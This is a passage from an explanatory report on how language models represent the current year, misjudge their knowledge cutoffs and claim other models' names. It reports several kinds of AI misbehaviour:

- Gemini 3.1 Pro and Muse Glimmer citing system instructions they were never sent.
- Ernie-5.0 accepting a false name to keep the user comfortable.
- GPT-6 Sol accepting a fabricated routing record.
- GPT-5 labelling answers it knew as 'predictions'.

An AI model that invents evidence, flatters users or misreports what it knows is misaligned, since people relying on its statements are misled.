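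The associative year is more accurate than the perplexity method only for the newer models. For the five models whose training text ends in September 2020, both methods miss by about half a year. For the eight whose training text ends in 2023, the associative year misses by a little over one year and the perplexity method by about four. The associative year was too early in eight of its nine misses. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but produced one large outlier, January 2029 for OLMo2-7B, whose training text ends in December 2023.

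The associative year seems to come directly from the statistics of the training text. OLMo2 is pre-trained in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, better selected one. Between the stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The team also counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in samples of the same text. The tipping point in those counts, which involve no neural network, moved from 2020 to 2024.

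The declarative year has a different history:

| Version of OLMo2 | Declarative year (spread across prompts) | Probability given to that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, after pre-training | 2011 (± 15.0) | 6.1% |
| 7B, after pre-training | 2016 (± 3.8) | 5.7% |
| 1B, after SFT | 2023 (± 0.0) | 60.0% |
| 7B, after SFT | 2023 (± 0.0) | 52.5% |

Before SFT, the models have no settled answer for the current year. After SFT, they answer every prompt with the same year, the most common one in the SFT data, and with roughly ten times the confidence. The associative year hardly changes during post-training.

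To find out what SFT contributes, the team repeated it on the 1B model after removing every example that contained a number of 1000 or more. The resulting model still named a single year, 2021, with 19% confidence. A control model trained on the full data named 2023 with 47.5% confidence. Learning to follow instructions therefore seems to be enough to make the answer consistent, while the dates in the examples help determine which year the model names.

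### Finding a year direction

The team then looked inside OLMo2-7B to see how the year in a prompt determines the tense of the verb. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. A *direction* is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the list, used to combine the list into a single weighted sum.

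The experiment swaps that number between two runs. Suppose one run reads "In 1850, there" and the other "In 2150, there". The researchers put the number from the 2150 run into the 1850 run and leave everything else unchanged. If the model now prefers "will" to "was", the direction carries the information about the year that the verb depends on. A search procedure adjusted the direction on 20,480 such pairs, and the researchers tested it on 1,024 others. The search found a direction that worked from layer 4 to layer 22, at the last token of the year.

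A search this flexible might find a seemingly meaningful direction in any large set of numbers, so it needs controls. A random direction gave the expected tense in 14% of the test pairs, the same share in which both prompts called for the same tense anyway. The same search on a model with random weights got 0%. Swapping in the number from phrases without a year, such as "In summary there", mostly failed. Swapping in the number from a sum such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is" worked over 90% of the time in five early layers but rarely in late ones. The direction therefore seems to begin as a code for four-digit numbers and become specific to dates in later layers.

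The direction represents the year mentioned in the sentence. The experiment did not find a separate representation of the current year. On this evidence, the associative year is just the point at which the verbs the model links with years change from past to future tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues compare this to recalling a fact, with the year as the subject and the tense as a fact about it.

The researchers also switched off parts of the network, five layers and one token at a time. The tense task depended most on the early layers at the year and the later layers at the final token. For the declarative year, the important tokens and layers differed across the four wordings they tried, which included "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The most influential token was often the first one, even when it had nothing to do with time. Models are known to direct a lot of attention to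 the first token regardless of what it is. The researchers conclude that the two years rely on different mechanisms.

This is moderate evidence by itself. Failing to find a common pathway across four wordings doesn't prove that none exists, and the two tasks needed different measures, one based on verbs and the other on the first three digits of a year. The attempts to change the two years are stronger evidence.

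### Trying to change the year

The team tried three methods on OLMo2-1B. The simplest was a system prompt stating "The current year is" followed by a target year, for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When SFT had included system prompts of this kind, the model's declarative year matched the target 94.6% of the time. Without them in SFT, it matched 50.7% of the time, so the model partly learns in SFT to use a date from the system prompt. The associative year matched only 1.7% of the time, or for about six target years. It always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so at most twelve targets could have matched.

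The second method was SFT on data in which the team shifted every date by a fixed number of years. The third was weight editing, which alters a small part of the network to change a particular association. The team used one editing technique, ROME, to rewrite the single fact of what year it is, and another, MEMIT, to rewrite the links between many years and their tenses. Each cell below gives the declarative year and then the associative year.

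| Target | System prompt | SFT on shifted dates | Edit aimed at the declarative year | Edit aimed at the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
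| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The last two columns are the strongest evidence that the two years are separate. Each edit changes the year it targets and leaves the other in the early 2020s. If both years came from one stored value, each edit should have changed both.

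The results for shifted SFT are harder to interpret. Van Adrichem and colleagues count 2017, 2029 and 2041 as partial successes because the associative year ended up within three years of the target. But it also came out as 2020 when the target was 1988, 2005 or 2008, so the 2017 result probably isn't a shift. The large apparent moves forward for 2041 and 2058 are also uncertain, because the associative year is defined as the first year in which the odds tip, even if they later tip back. The team also scored how cleanly each model switched from the past tense to the other forms at the target year. The models aimed at 2041 and 2058 scored worse than if they had given both tenses even odds for every year, so their use of tense had probably become muddled rather than moved to a new present. The edits aimed at the associative year produced a nearly clean switch.

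To explain why prompting does so little, the team cites *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026). In models' internal representations, historical years lie along a smooth curve, which comes from how often words appear near each other in text. This kind of structure can survive drastic changes to those statistics, such as deleting every sentence that mentions two months together. This fits only loosely with how little prompting shifts the associative year, because the deletions change the training data, whereas a system prompt changes the input to a trained model.

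The OLMo2-1B results also don't fully generalize to other models. Nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families received the same 351 target years in a system prompt. Qwen3.5-9B followed the general pattern closely, getting the declarative year right every time and the associative year right 1.1% of the time. But Qwen3.5-27B, the largest Qwen model tested, got the associative year exactly right for 53.3% of the targets, and Gemma 3 4B's associative year matched the target more often (39.9%) than its declarative year did (23.1%). Model size did not predict the result. A prompt can therefore change the associative year in some models, but it did not do so reliably in any of them.

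### A model that repeats the right date

These experiments suggest an explanation for some of Gemini's behavior, although the Stanford team did not test this inference. A date in the system prompt may be enough for a model to answer "2026" when asked for the year, even if it still associates 2026 with the future tense. A news report about 2026 in the past tense would then look odd to the model. Text written before 2026 would use the past tense for that year mostly in fiction, satire and imagined scenarios, which are close to the explanations Gemini gave in Kaufman's traces.

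In the OLMo2 experiments, SFT easily changed the declarative year but barely changed the associative year. Google DeepMind's students that didn't dispute that the year was 2026 may therefore still have had an old associative year. Google DeepMind could check this by measuring the associative year in both the students that disputed the date and those that didn't.

A correct answer about the date is also weak evidence, because the model may only be copying it. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, found that GPT-5.1 could give the day's date even when the user's prompt didn't contain it, because the provider had inserted it where the user couldn't see it. They also found that changing only the date in the system prompt moved some models' scores on mathematics problems by up to 14 percentage points, with no date consistently better than another. An inserted date can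 therefore affect a model's other work, but not necessarily in the way that information about the date should.

Studies of changing facts show a similar gap in larger models. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 20 models that knew about the reform, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, by asking which province various old addresses are in. Fourteen of them gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers, unless the question contained a date or mentioned the reform. In a follow-up on 80 addresses, with reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time when the system prompt included the current date.

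With reasoning switched on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Reasoning and the position of the date both changed in that comparison, so it's unclear which of them helped. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) provides some separate evidence that reasoning helps. In its experiment, researchers told models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. GPT-4o and two other models managed this about 82.5% of the time when the question asked directly about something that had changed, but only 19.2% of the time when the change mattered indirectly. For instance, a model whose knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, since it can't know about the pandemic that delayed them. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got about 70% of these indirect cases right.

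These results concern facts rather than verb tense, so the cause may be different. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) provides a closer comparison. In four open base models that preferred an outdated officeholder but had also learned the newer name, a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of cases. Stating a date therefore works much better for recalling some of what a model learned in pre-training than it did for changing OLMo2-1B's verb tense.

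A model can reason correctly that time has passed and still give an answer that ignores it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations in which a user returns after an appointment has passed and asks how to plan their evening. In 342 of 346 reasoning traces, the model stated that the date had passed, but 116 of those traces led to an answer that still told the user to prepare for the appointment. The error probably comes from the old plan in the conversation rather than an old year in the weights, so it is only a parallel to errors about the current year. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made no such mistake in 84 responses, and a note saying that the date had passed removed the error in all the models.

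The Stanford team could edit only small models and tested none above 27 billion parameters. They also measured only the next word, whereas Gemini's disbelief developed over long stretches of reasoning. Nobody outside Google can take the same internal measurements in Gemini. A more direct test of the inference would be to take an open model that disputes documents from 2026, change only its associative year to 2026, and see whether it stops disputing them.

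## What models say about their knowledge cutoff, and what they know

The associative year is an estimate of when a model's training text ends, made without asking the model anything. Most people ask the model for its cutoff or look up the date its developer publishes. Those two dates often differ, and either can be two years away from the last events the model can answer questions about.

### Four different cutoffs

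"Knowledge cutoff" can mean at least four dates. The *stated cutoff* is the date the developer publishes, and the *reported cutoff* is the date the model gives when asked. The *knowledge boundary* is the last date about which the model still answers questions correctly. The *claim boundary* is the last date about which it still claims to know the answers. Researchers need a test with many dated questions to find either boundary.

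Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared all four dates, using facts about the US economy and stock market:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Reported cutoff | Knowledge boundary | Claim boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None published | July 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
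| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

The dates nearly coincide for GPT-5. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, they span two and a half years, even though the model's stated cutoff matches Meta's exactly. A model can evidently repeat its official cutoff even when that date doesn't describe which questions it can answer.

Some developers publish more than one cutoff date. Anthropic lists both the end of a model's training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. For Claude Fable 5.1, the two dates are the same.

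A stated cutoff can also be too early. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that it may cover only the pre-training data, while user feedback that the developer collected later leaks a little information about subsequent events. They say a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past the stated date. Asking the model may not reveal this later knowledge, since one model they describe denied knowing about any event from November 2023 onward.

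### Why the final months are thin

People keep writing about the events of any month for years. If a bank fails in March, reporters cover it that week, analysts publish longer accounts over the following months, and historians still mention it years later. Training data that ends in April contains little about the failure beyond the first reports.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of everything people will ever write about a month appears within a year of it, half of the remainder in the year after that, and so on. The share that exists k months later is then:

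share(k) = 1 − (1/2)^(k/12)

The collection has only 16% of the eventual text for a month three months before the cutoff, 50% for a month one year before, and 88% for a month three years before. If a model places its cutoff where its knowledge drops below half the usual coverage, the date will be a year too early. An estimate of today's date based on that cutoff will include the same error.

The real effect could be large. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year follows the word "In" in samples of OLMo2's pre-training text, which runs to December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second. Delayed writing probably doesn't explain all of this, because the collection also contains many old pages, which tend to mention the year they were written.

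Old pages complicate the other evidence too. The perplexity method from the previous section, which comes from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), placed the cutoff 6 to 63 months too early for all 13 base models in the Stanford comparison. Ai2, the institute behind OLMo2, points out that even a recent web crawl can include outdated pages, and that software for removing near-duplicates affects which version of a page survives. A model might therefore look out of date because it was trained on an old copy of an article, even if plenty of recent text existed.

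A test on *New York Times* articles, which rarely change after publication, fits this second explanation. On these articles, the perplexity method correctly placed the cutoff in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. But Cheng and colleagues could run this test only on older models, and the method's largest errors are on newer ones. So the bias towards early dates is well supported, but these measurements don't show how much of it comes from sparse data for the final months.

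### What models answer when asked for their cutoff

If sparse training data from the months before a cutoff affects a model's own estimate, reported cutoffs should be too early more often than too late. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) compares the cutoffs reported by 23 models with those stated by their developers. Seventeen models reported an earlier date than their developer did, six reported the same date, and none reported a later one. Grok-4, for example, placed its cutoff in late 2023, although xAI gives November 2024.

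The direction fits, but some of the answers seem to repeat other models' dates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b both reported September 2021, almost three years before their stated cutoff of July 2024. September 2021 is also the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that people wrote a lot about. A model that learned the answer from text about ChatGPT would give that date even if it knew a lot about later years.

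To measure what the models knew, Pęzik and colleagues wrote a test of 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. They chose questions whose answers would have been hard to predict, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They instructed each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference, and an algorithm searched for dates when the scores changed abruptly.

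Many models had more than one date after which their scores dropped. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop marks the end of one training stage, which Anthropic followed with a more selective update. On this view, a model has several partial cutoffs, and Claude Sonnet 4's stated cutoff of January 2025 does not reflect its patchier knowledge of the nearly two years before it.

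That reading is less certain because eleven models from nine developers, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Mistral, had the first of their two drops on either February 19 or February 26, 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training stage at the same time. A change in the web text they all use, or in the difficulty of the questions, seems a more plausible explanation.

Claude Sonnet 4 also declined to answer 28.7% of the questions before the first drop and 46.8% between the two drops. If refusals scored zero, its average on the questions it did answer was about 1.75 in both periods (1.25 / 0.713 and 0.93 / 0.532). It may have declined more questions about 2023 and 2024 because it knew less about those years and recognized this, or because it was more hesitant about recent dates regardless of what it knew.

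gpt-oss-120b showed much less restraint. It reported a very cautious cutoff of September 2021, and if it had acted on that date, it would have declined nearly every question about later events. Instead, it declined only 5.9% of the questions about events before September 2023, when its scores dropped, and 32.2% of those about events after that. By the same calculation, its answers about events after September 2023 averaged only about 0.28 out of 2, so most of them were wrong.

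Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. After their last drop, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions and Google's small open-weight Gemma 3 4B only 13%. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test on notable world events, the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 refused unusually often even on events before its stated cutoff. A refusal therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the answer, and a test that counts only correct answers can underestimate the model's knowledge.

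### Knowing, and claiming to know

Qian and colleagues built their benchmark, FinDendro, to separate what a model knows from what it claims to know. They built it because people test a model's skill at financial forecasting by asking it to "predict" past prices, which doesn't measure skill if the model already knows the prices. To guard against this, testers rely on the model's stated cutoff, ask it what it knows, or tell it to answer as of a past date.

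FinDendro contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. They cover monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. For a numerical fact, the model first chooses among four values, spaced about one typical monthly change apart. A separate prompt lists each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". The model picks one of these eight options, which shows both its answer and whether it claims to know it.

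A model could do well on such questions without knowing the facts, because many figures barely move from month to month. Qian and colleagues therefore excluded the 47% of numerical facts for which repeating the previous month's value would have given the right answer. This left 1,007. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so they gave equal weight to increases, decreases and no change, and a model that always answered "unchanged" would score only one third. With all 333 rate decisions included, the expected score from guessing is:

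(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

The accuracy in the second column below refers to these 1,340 controlled facts, and the other columns to the full set.

| Model | Right on controlled facts | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
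| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Newer models exist, and they may behave differently. FinDendro tested none of Anthropic's current models, for example, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

GPT-5 was right far more often than it claimed to know the answer. For instance, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "guessed" the correct $55.51. Overall, it was right about 61% of the facts it denied knowing. A denial isn't necessarily false, because recognizing a price among four options is easier than producing it, and someone who is 61% sure of a share price might well say they don't know it. But the 61% combines two periods. GPT-5 was right about 75% of the time on controlled facts up to its knowledge boundary, and 33% of the time, close to chance, on later ones. It used the same words to deny knowing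 both, although it could usually identify the earlier facts and had almost certainly never seen the later ones.

A model's claims about what it knows do carry some information. When Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, GPT-5 was still 18 percentage points more accurate on the facts it claimed to know than on the rest. The difference was 39 points for GPT-4o but only 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

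The gap between what models claim to know and what they know depends largely on the type of fact. GPT-5 identified 59% of the share prices but claimed to know 5%, while GPT-4o identified 33% and claimed to know none. Claims and accuracy were much closer for interest-rate decisions. Models would produce this pattern if they assumed that language models don't memorize exact share prices, without checking whether they knew a particular one. That would resemble Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models describe themselves with a general theory of AI assistants.

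Telling models to answer as of a past date changed how often they claimed to know the outcome, but had little effect on accuracy. Qian and colleagues first asked GPT-5 to "predict" each value without giving a date, and it claimed to know the outcome already in 39% of cases. When they added a line such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023. Answer as you would on that date," that rate fell to 1%, while accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 63% to zero with no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate instead rose from 37% to 46%.

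The lower figure is not evidence of dishonesty, because the model was told to answer as someone on May 31, 2023, who would not know June's inflation rate. But the model ignored that role when it chose a value. On controlled facts within its knowledge boundary, GPT-5 labeled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those predictions were right. Its accuracy fell to 39% on facts after the boundary. An analyst who took the labels at face value would therefore greatly overestimate the model's ability to forecast.

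Llama-3.3-70B erred in the other direction. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. In this analysis, knowledge ends when accuracy, averaged over two quarters, drops below the midpoint between chance and the model's 2015–2020 level, and claims end when their rate drops below half its level in those years. With thresholds of one third instead of one half, Llama's gap remained six to seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six, so GPT-4o's good result in the table of cutoffs is sensitive to the threshold.

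Llama's claims look more reasonable beside the results on news. Pęzik and colleagues found that the same model answered questions well about news through February 2023 and had some knowledge of news through September of that year. It had clearly learned about 2022, but not that year's exact financial figures. Its claims may therefore reflect its general familiarity with a period and overlook that its knowledge of obscure details ends sooner.

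If training data contains little text about the months just before the cutoff, a model's knowledge of obscure facts would end earlier than its knowledge of famous events. A famous event generates plenty of text within weeks, but a model may not learn a monthly exchange rate until it has appeared in years of later tables and analyses. For Llama-3.3-70B, the boundary on the financial test comes about 20 months before the first drop on the news test. This gap roughly indicates the size of the effect, although the two tests also differ in format and scoring.

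### When the date in the prompt contradicts the cutoff

A cutoff can affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. Many open-weight models come with a chat template, code that formats a conversation before the model reads it. The template for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 prints a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 just above the current date. (This may be why four Llama models reported exactly the stated cutoff to Pęzik and colleagues, since the date could have been in their prompts.)

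Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the current date in the templates of six models. They used a search algorithm to find which of about 3.7 million possible date strings most altered each model's output. When the date was February 25, 1941, Llama-3.2-3B scored 18.8 percentage points lower on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as anatomy and algebra. With a date in September 1963, it scored 20.8 points lower on an instruction-following test.

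Zahran and colleagues read all 41 answers that two other dates in 1963 had turned from right to wrong, and found that 25 were refusals. The model probably still had the knowledge, because the loss for the 1941 date shrank from 18.8 points to 5.2 when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters instead of having the model write a reply.

One explanation is that a current date of 1941 makes no sense for a model whose knowledge ends in 2023. To test this, Zahran and colleagues also changed the cutoff line. With a cutoff of 1900, which put both dates after it, the loss disappeared on the multiple-choice questions and fell to 5.2 points on the instructions, so the cutoff line matters. But the losses also fell, to 7.3 and 12.5 points, with a cutoff of 3000, which left both dates before it. If the order of the two dates were the whole cause, the losses should have stayed the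 same.

Other results also count against a general check for contradictions. Llama-3.1-8B lost the most accuracy, 36.5 points, when the date was January 17, 3846, long after its cutoff, but July 14 of the same year caused no loss. January 1, 1970 and January 1, 2000 both fall before the cutoff, but they had no more effect than random dates. The other four models' templates also print a cutoff, and none of those models lost accuracy through refusals. The refusals seem to depend on particular strings that the search happened to find. None of the scored dates from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss in any model, so users with a correct clock are unlikely to see the problem.

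Most of the 25 refusals gave no reason beyond "I can't help with that", but six mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. In one of those six, the prompt had given December 2023 as the cutoff and 1963 as the current year. Llama-3.2-3B resolved the contradiction by moving its own cutoff back sixty years, writing "as my knowledge stopped in 1963".

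## Models that claim another model's name and history

DeepSeek V3 has identified itself as ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has answered a plain "hi" by identifying itself as Anthropic's Claude. Some models also present parts of the other model's history as their own, such as its maker and release date. These errors occur even though a model's name should be easier for it to get right than its knowledge cutoff, because the developer can put the name in as many example answers as it likes.

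### How often models give a false name

In an early study, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested 27 models with up to 77 questions about identity. Seven models gave false answers, mostly about who had created them. Hardly any got their own name wrong, probably because developers had already fixed an error that many users reported. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, had earlier seemed to name OpenAI as its developer, but by the time of the study it answered every identity question with the same correct statement.

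Two larger surveys in 2026 found that false names were still common. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* describes the first, and the second, a follow-up, covered more models and languages. Both surveys accessed the models mainly through OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many companies, and neither used a system prompt. Some hosting companies insert a hidden prompt that could supply a name or mask one, so the surveys had to exclude those hosts. The second survey identified them by sending very short messages such as "hi" and checking whether the model received many more tokens than the message and its formatting should need.

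| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 190 |
| Languages | English and Chinese | Eight, including Japanese, Russian and Spanish |
| Answers per model | 56 | 320 |
| Method of finding false names | Searching answers and reasoning traces for other models' names | Having GPT-4o-mini extract the claimed name from each answer |
| Models that gave a false name at least once | 38 (37%) | About 60% |

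The rise from 37% to 60% doesn't mean that the problem got worse, because the second survey collected 320 answers from each model and the first only 56. A model that gives a false name at random in one of every 200 answers has a 24% chance of doing so at least once in 56 answers, and an 80% chance in 320. The rates of false names in the second survey are more informative. The median model gave a false name in under 1% of its answers, or at most three, while the share across all models was about 8%, so a minority of models must account for most of the false names. In the first survey, the highest rates were 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, 39% for Kimi K2.5 and 27% for Step 3.5 Flash.

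How often models give a false name depends heavily on the language of the question. English questions produced the fewest false names and Japanese questions the most. Claude Opus 4.8 gave false names only in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often gave them in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "ChatGPT" when asked in Chinese for its name, and "DeepSeek" when asked in Chinese which company had developed it. One likely reason is that AI-written Chinese text comes from DeepSeek more often than AI-written English text does. Alibaba may have taught the Qwen2.5 models their name mainly in Chinese, which would explain their result, but that is a guess.

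Models differ in how consistently they give the same false name. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a false name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time, and the instruction-tuned OLMo models were similarly consistent in claiming to be ChatGPT. Perceptron Mk1 gave a false name in 88% of its answers, but it used more than a dozen names, and the most common one made up less than half of the false names it gave. Kimi's self-model seems to include a second, wrong name, while Perceptron's seems to have no settled name.

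The second survey also asked leading questions of the form "Are you Claude?", with ten well-known names (excluding the model's own) and three invented ones, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt, as controls. A model that agrees it is Solace probably agrees with anything, so its agreement that it is Claude means little. More models accepted Qwen than any other name, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Mistral or Llama, so a general tendency to say yes can't explain the whole pattern.

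In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked models about their identity indirectly. In one of their 12 prompts, the user has forgotten which model this is and needs the right website to sort out a subscription. In another, a detective in a low-budget film has to name the organization that made the model. If the model evaded, a second model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. A judge model then read the whole conversation. The strict score is the share of conversations in which the model directly claimed a false identity, and the lenient score adds hedged and role-played claims.

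Of the 16 models, MiniMax-M2.5 did worst, at 82% strict and 96% lenient, while GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B scored close to zero. The strict score fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for its successor, K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. These drops are more reliable than the scores. A mention of OpenAI in a model's detective story isn't necessarily a claim about the model, and when Krishna and Jain checked some verdicts by hand, they found that the judge was inconsistent in separating direct claims from indirect ones.

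In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) tested models with no system prompt. The latest Claude and OpenAI models could mostly identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but they couldn't identify their size or release.

### Borrowed histories

A model that claims another model's name often states other false facts about itself. In the first survey, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Flash said that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in April 2024, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024. A Kimi model in the second survey said that Claude was "the name Anthropic gave me". Li and colleagues list an older example, in which a user asked Google's Bard in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, and Bard said yes. Bard then denied that Google had developed it, and did not change its answer when the user asked again in English.

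Models that claim another model's name seem to fill in details such as their knowledge cutoff from what they know about that name. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, researchers told seven models in the system prompt that they were some other model. Most accepted the new identity and changed their stated knowledge cutoffs to match. The cutoff a model reports can therefore depend on the name it has adopted, regardless of what its training data contains.

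The same source describes related tests by Ryan Greenblatt on Kimi K3. When Greenblatt prefilled the start of the model's answer, K3 could complete it with a dated version string such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which Claude models never give when describing themselves. Developers' code and API logs contain such strings, so K3 could have learned this part of its false history from text about Claude rather than from Claude's descriptions of itself.

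### What models say when told their real name

In the first survey, the researcher continued some of the conversations by asking "How do you know who you are?" or "What if I told you that you're actually [the model's real name]?" The replies varied widely.

Kimi K2 Thinking replied, "My identity isn't a belief I hold that could be changed by persuasion," and called its identity a property of its weights, training data and architecture. This is partly right, since the weights determine which model is running, and no argument can change that. But the model can't read its weights, so what it says about them is an assumption in its self-model that can be wrong. It treated the fact that its identity is fixed as a reason to be certain which model it was.

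Kimi K2.5 gave opposite replies in two runs. In one, it said it would be skeptical of the correction, though not because it had "some unshakeable proof" of being Claude. In the other, it said it would have to take the correction seriously because it couldn't inspect its own code or weights. The model admitted the same ignorance and had the same evidence in both runs, so the difference probably came from the randomness in how models choose words.

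Qwen3.5 Plus, which had claimed to come from Google, gave in immediately. It told the user "You're absolutely right" and said it was Qwen3.5 from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. Being correct doesn't make this answer better founded than a refusal.

Bayes' rule shows when agreeing would be reasonable. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gives 70% to being Gemini, 20% to being Qwen and 10% to being something else. Suppose also that a user would tell it "you are Qwen" 80% of the time if that were true, and 5% of the time if it weren't. Then:

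P(Qwen | the user says Qwen) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%

A model in this position should change its answer to "probably Qwen", but it still has no grounds for saying "absolutely right". If it would have agreed just as quickly to a false name, the user learns nothing from its agreement. The mention of Tongyi Lab doesn't prove that the model is Qwen either, because any model trained on text about Qwen could name the lab. The researcher could have checked whether the model would accept a false name by telling it that it was Llama, but suggested only correct names in the follow-up questions.

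Other tests did use false names, with mixed results. In *The Aria Test*, Baidu's Ernie-5.0 went along with being called Aria, with no evidence that this was its name. In its reasoning trace, the model considered that the user might have confused it with another model and wondered whether to correct them, but decided to keep the reply friendly and make the user comfortable. By contrast, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, corrected the researchers and gave the right family name in all but six of 320 trials. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't write a reasoning trace first, were easier to confuse.

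Accepting a name from a system prompt is a different case. Developers often build products on someone else's model and rename the assistant, so "You are Kimi" may be an instruction to play a role. In the seven-model experiment, models gave the assigned name at least 90% of the time in 29 of 38 combinations of model and name. This shows that the models follow instructions but reveals little about how they weigh evidence.

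In September 2026, *The Mirror Test*, an experiment by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, asked models who they were and then showed them a fabricated routing record naming a different model. GPT-6 Sol accepted the false identity, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in all three of its sessions, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept their correct answers in all three of theirs. Three sessions per model is very little evidence, but GPT-6 Sol could have given a better answer by pointing out that anyone can type such a record into a conversation.

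Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly but supported its answer by citing system instructions, when the site had sent none. A model called Muse Glimmer 30B also cited system instructions it had not been sent. Both invented evidence for their claims, as Gemini 3 did with its signs of forgery.

### Where the false names come from

The oldest explanation is that models learn from pre-training what an AI assistant is usually called, which after late 2022 was ChatGPT. A commenter on the first survey pointed out that models trained on older text, and not given a name in post-training, sometimes say they are Siri or Alexa. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that the pre-training text of OLMo-3 contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and only 65,831 of DeepSeek. It also describes the best experiment on the question.

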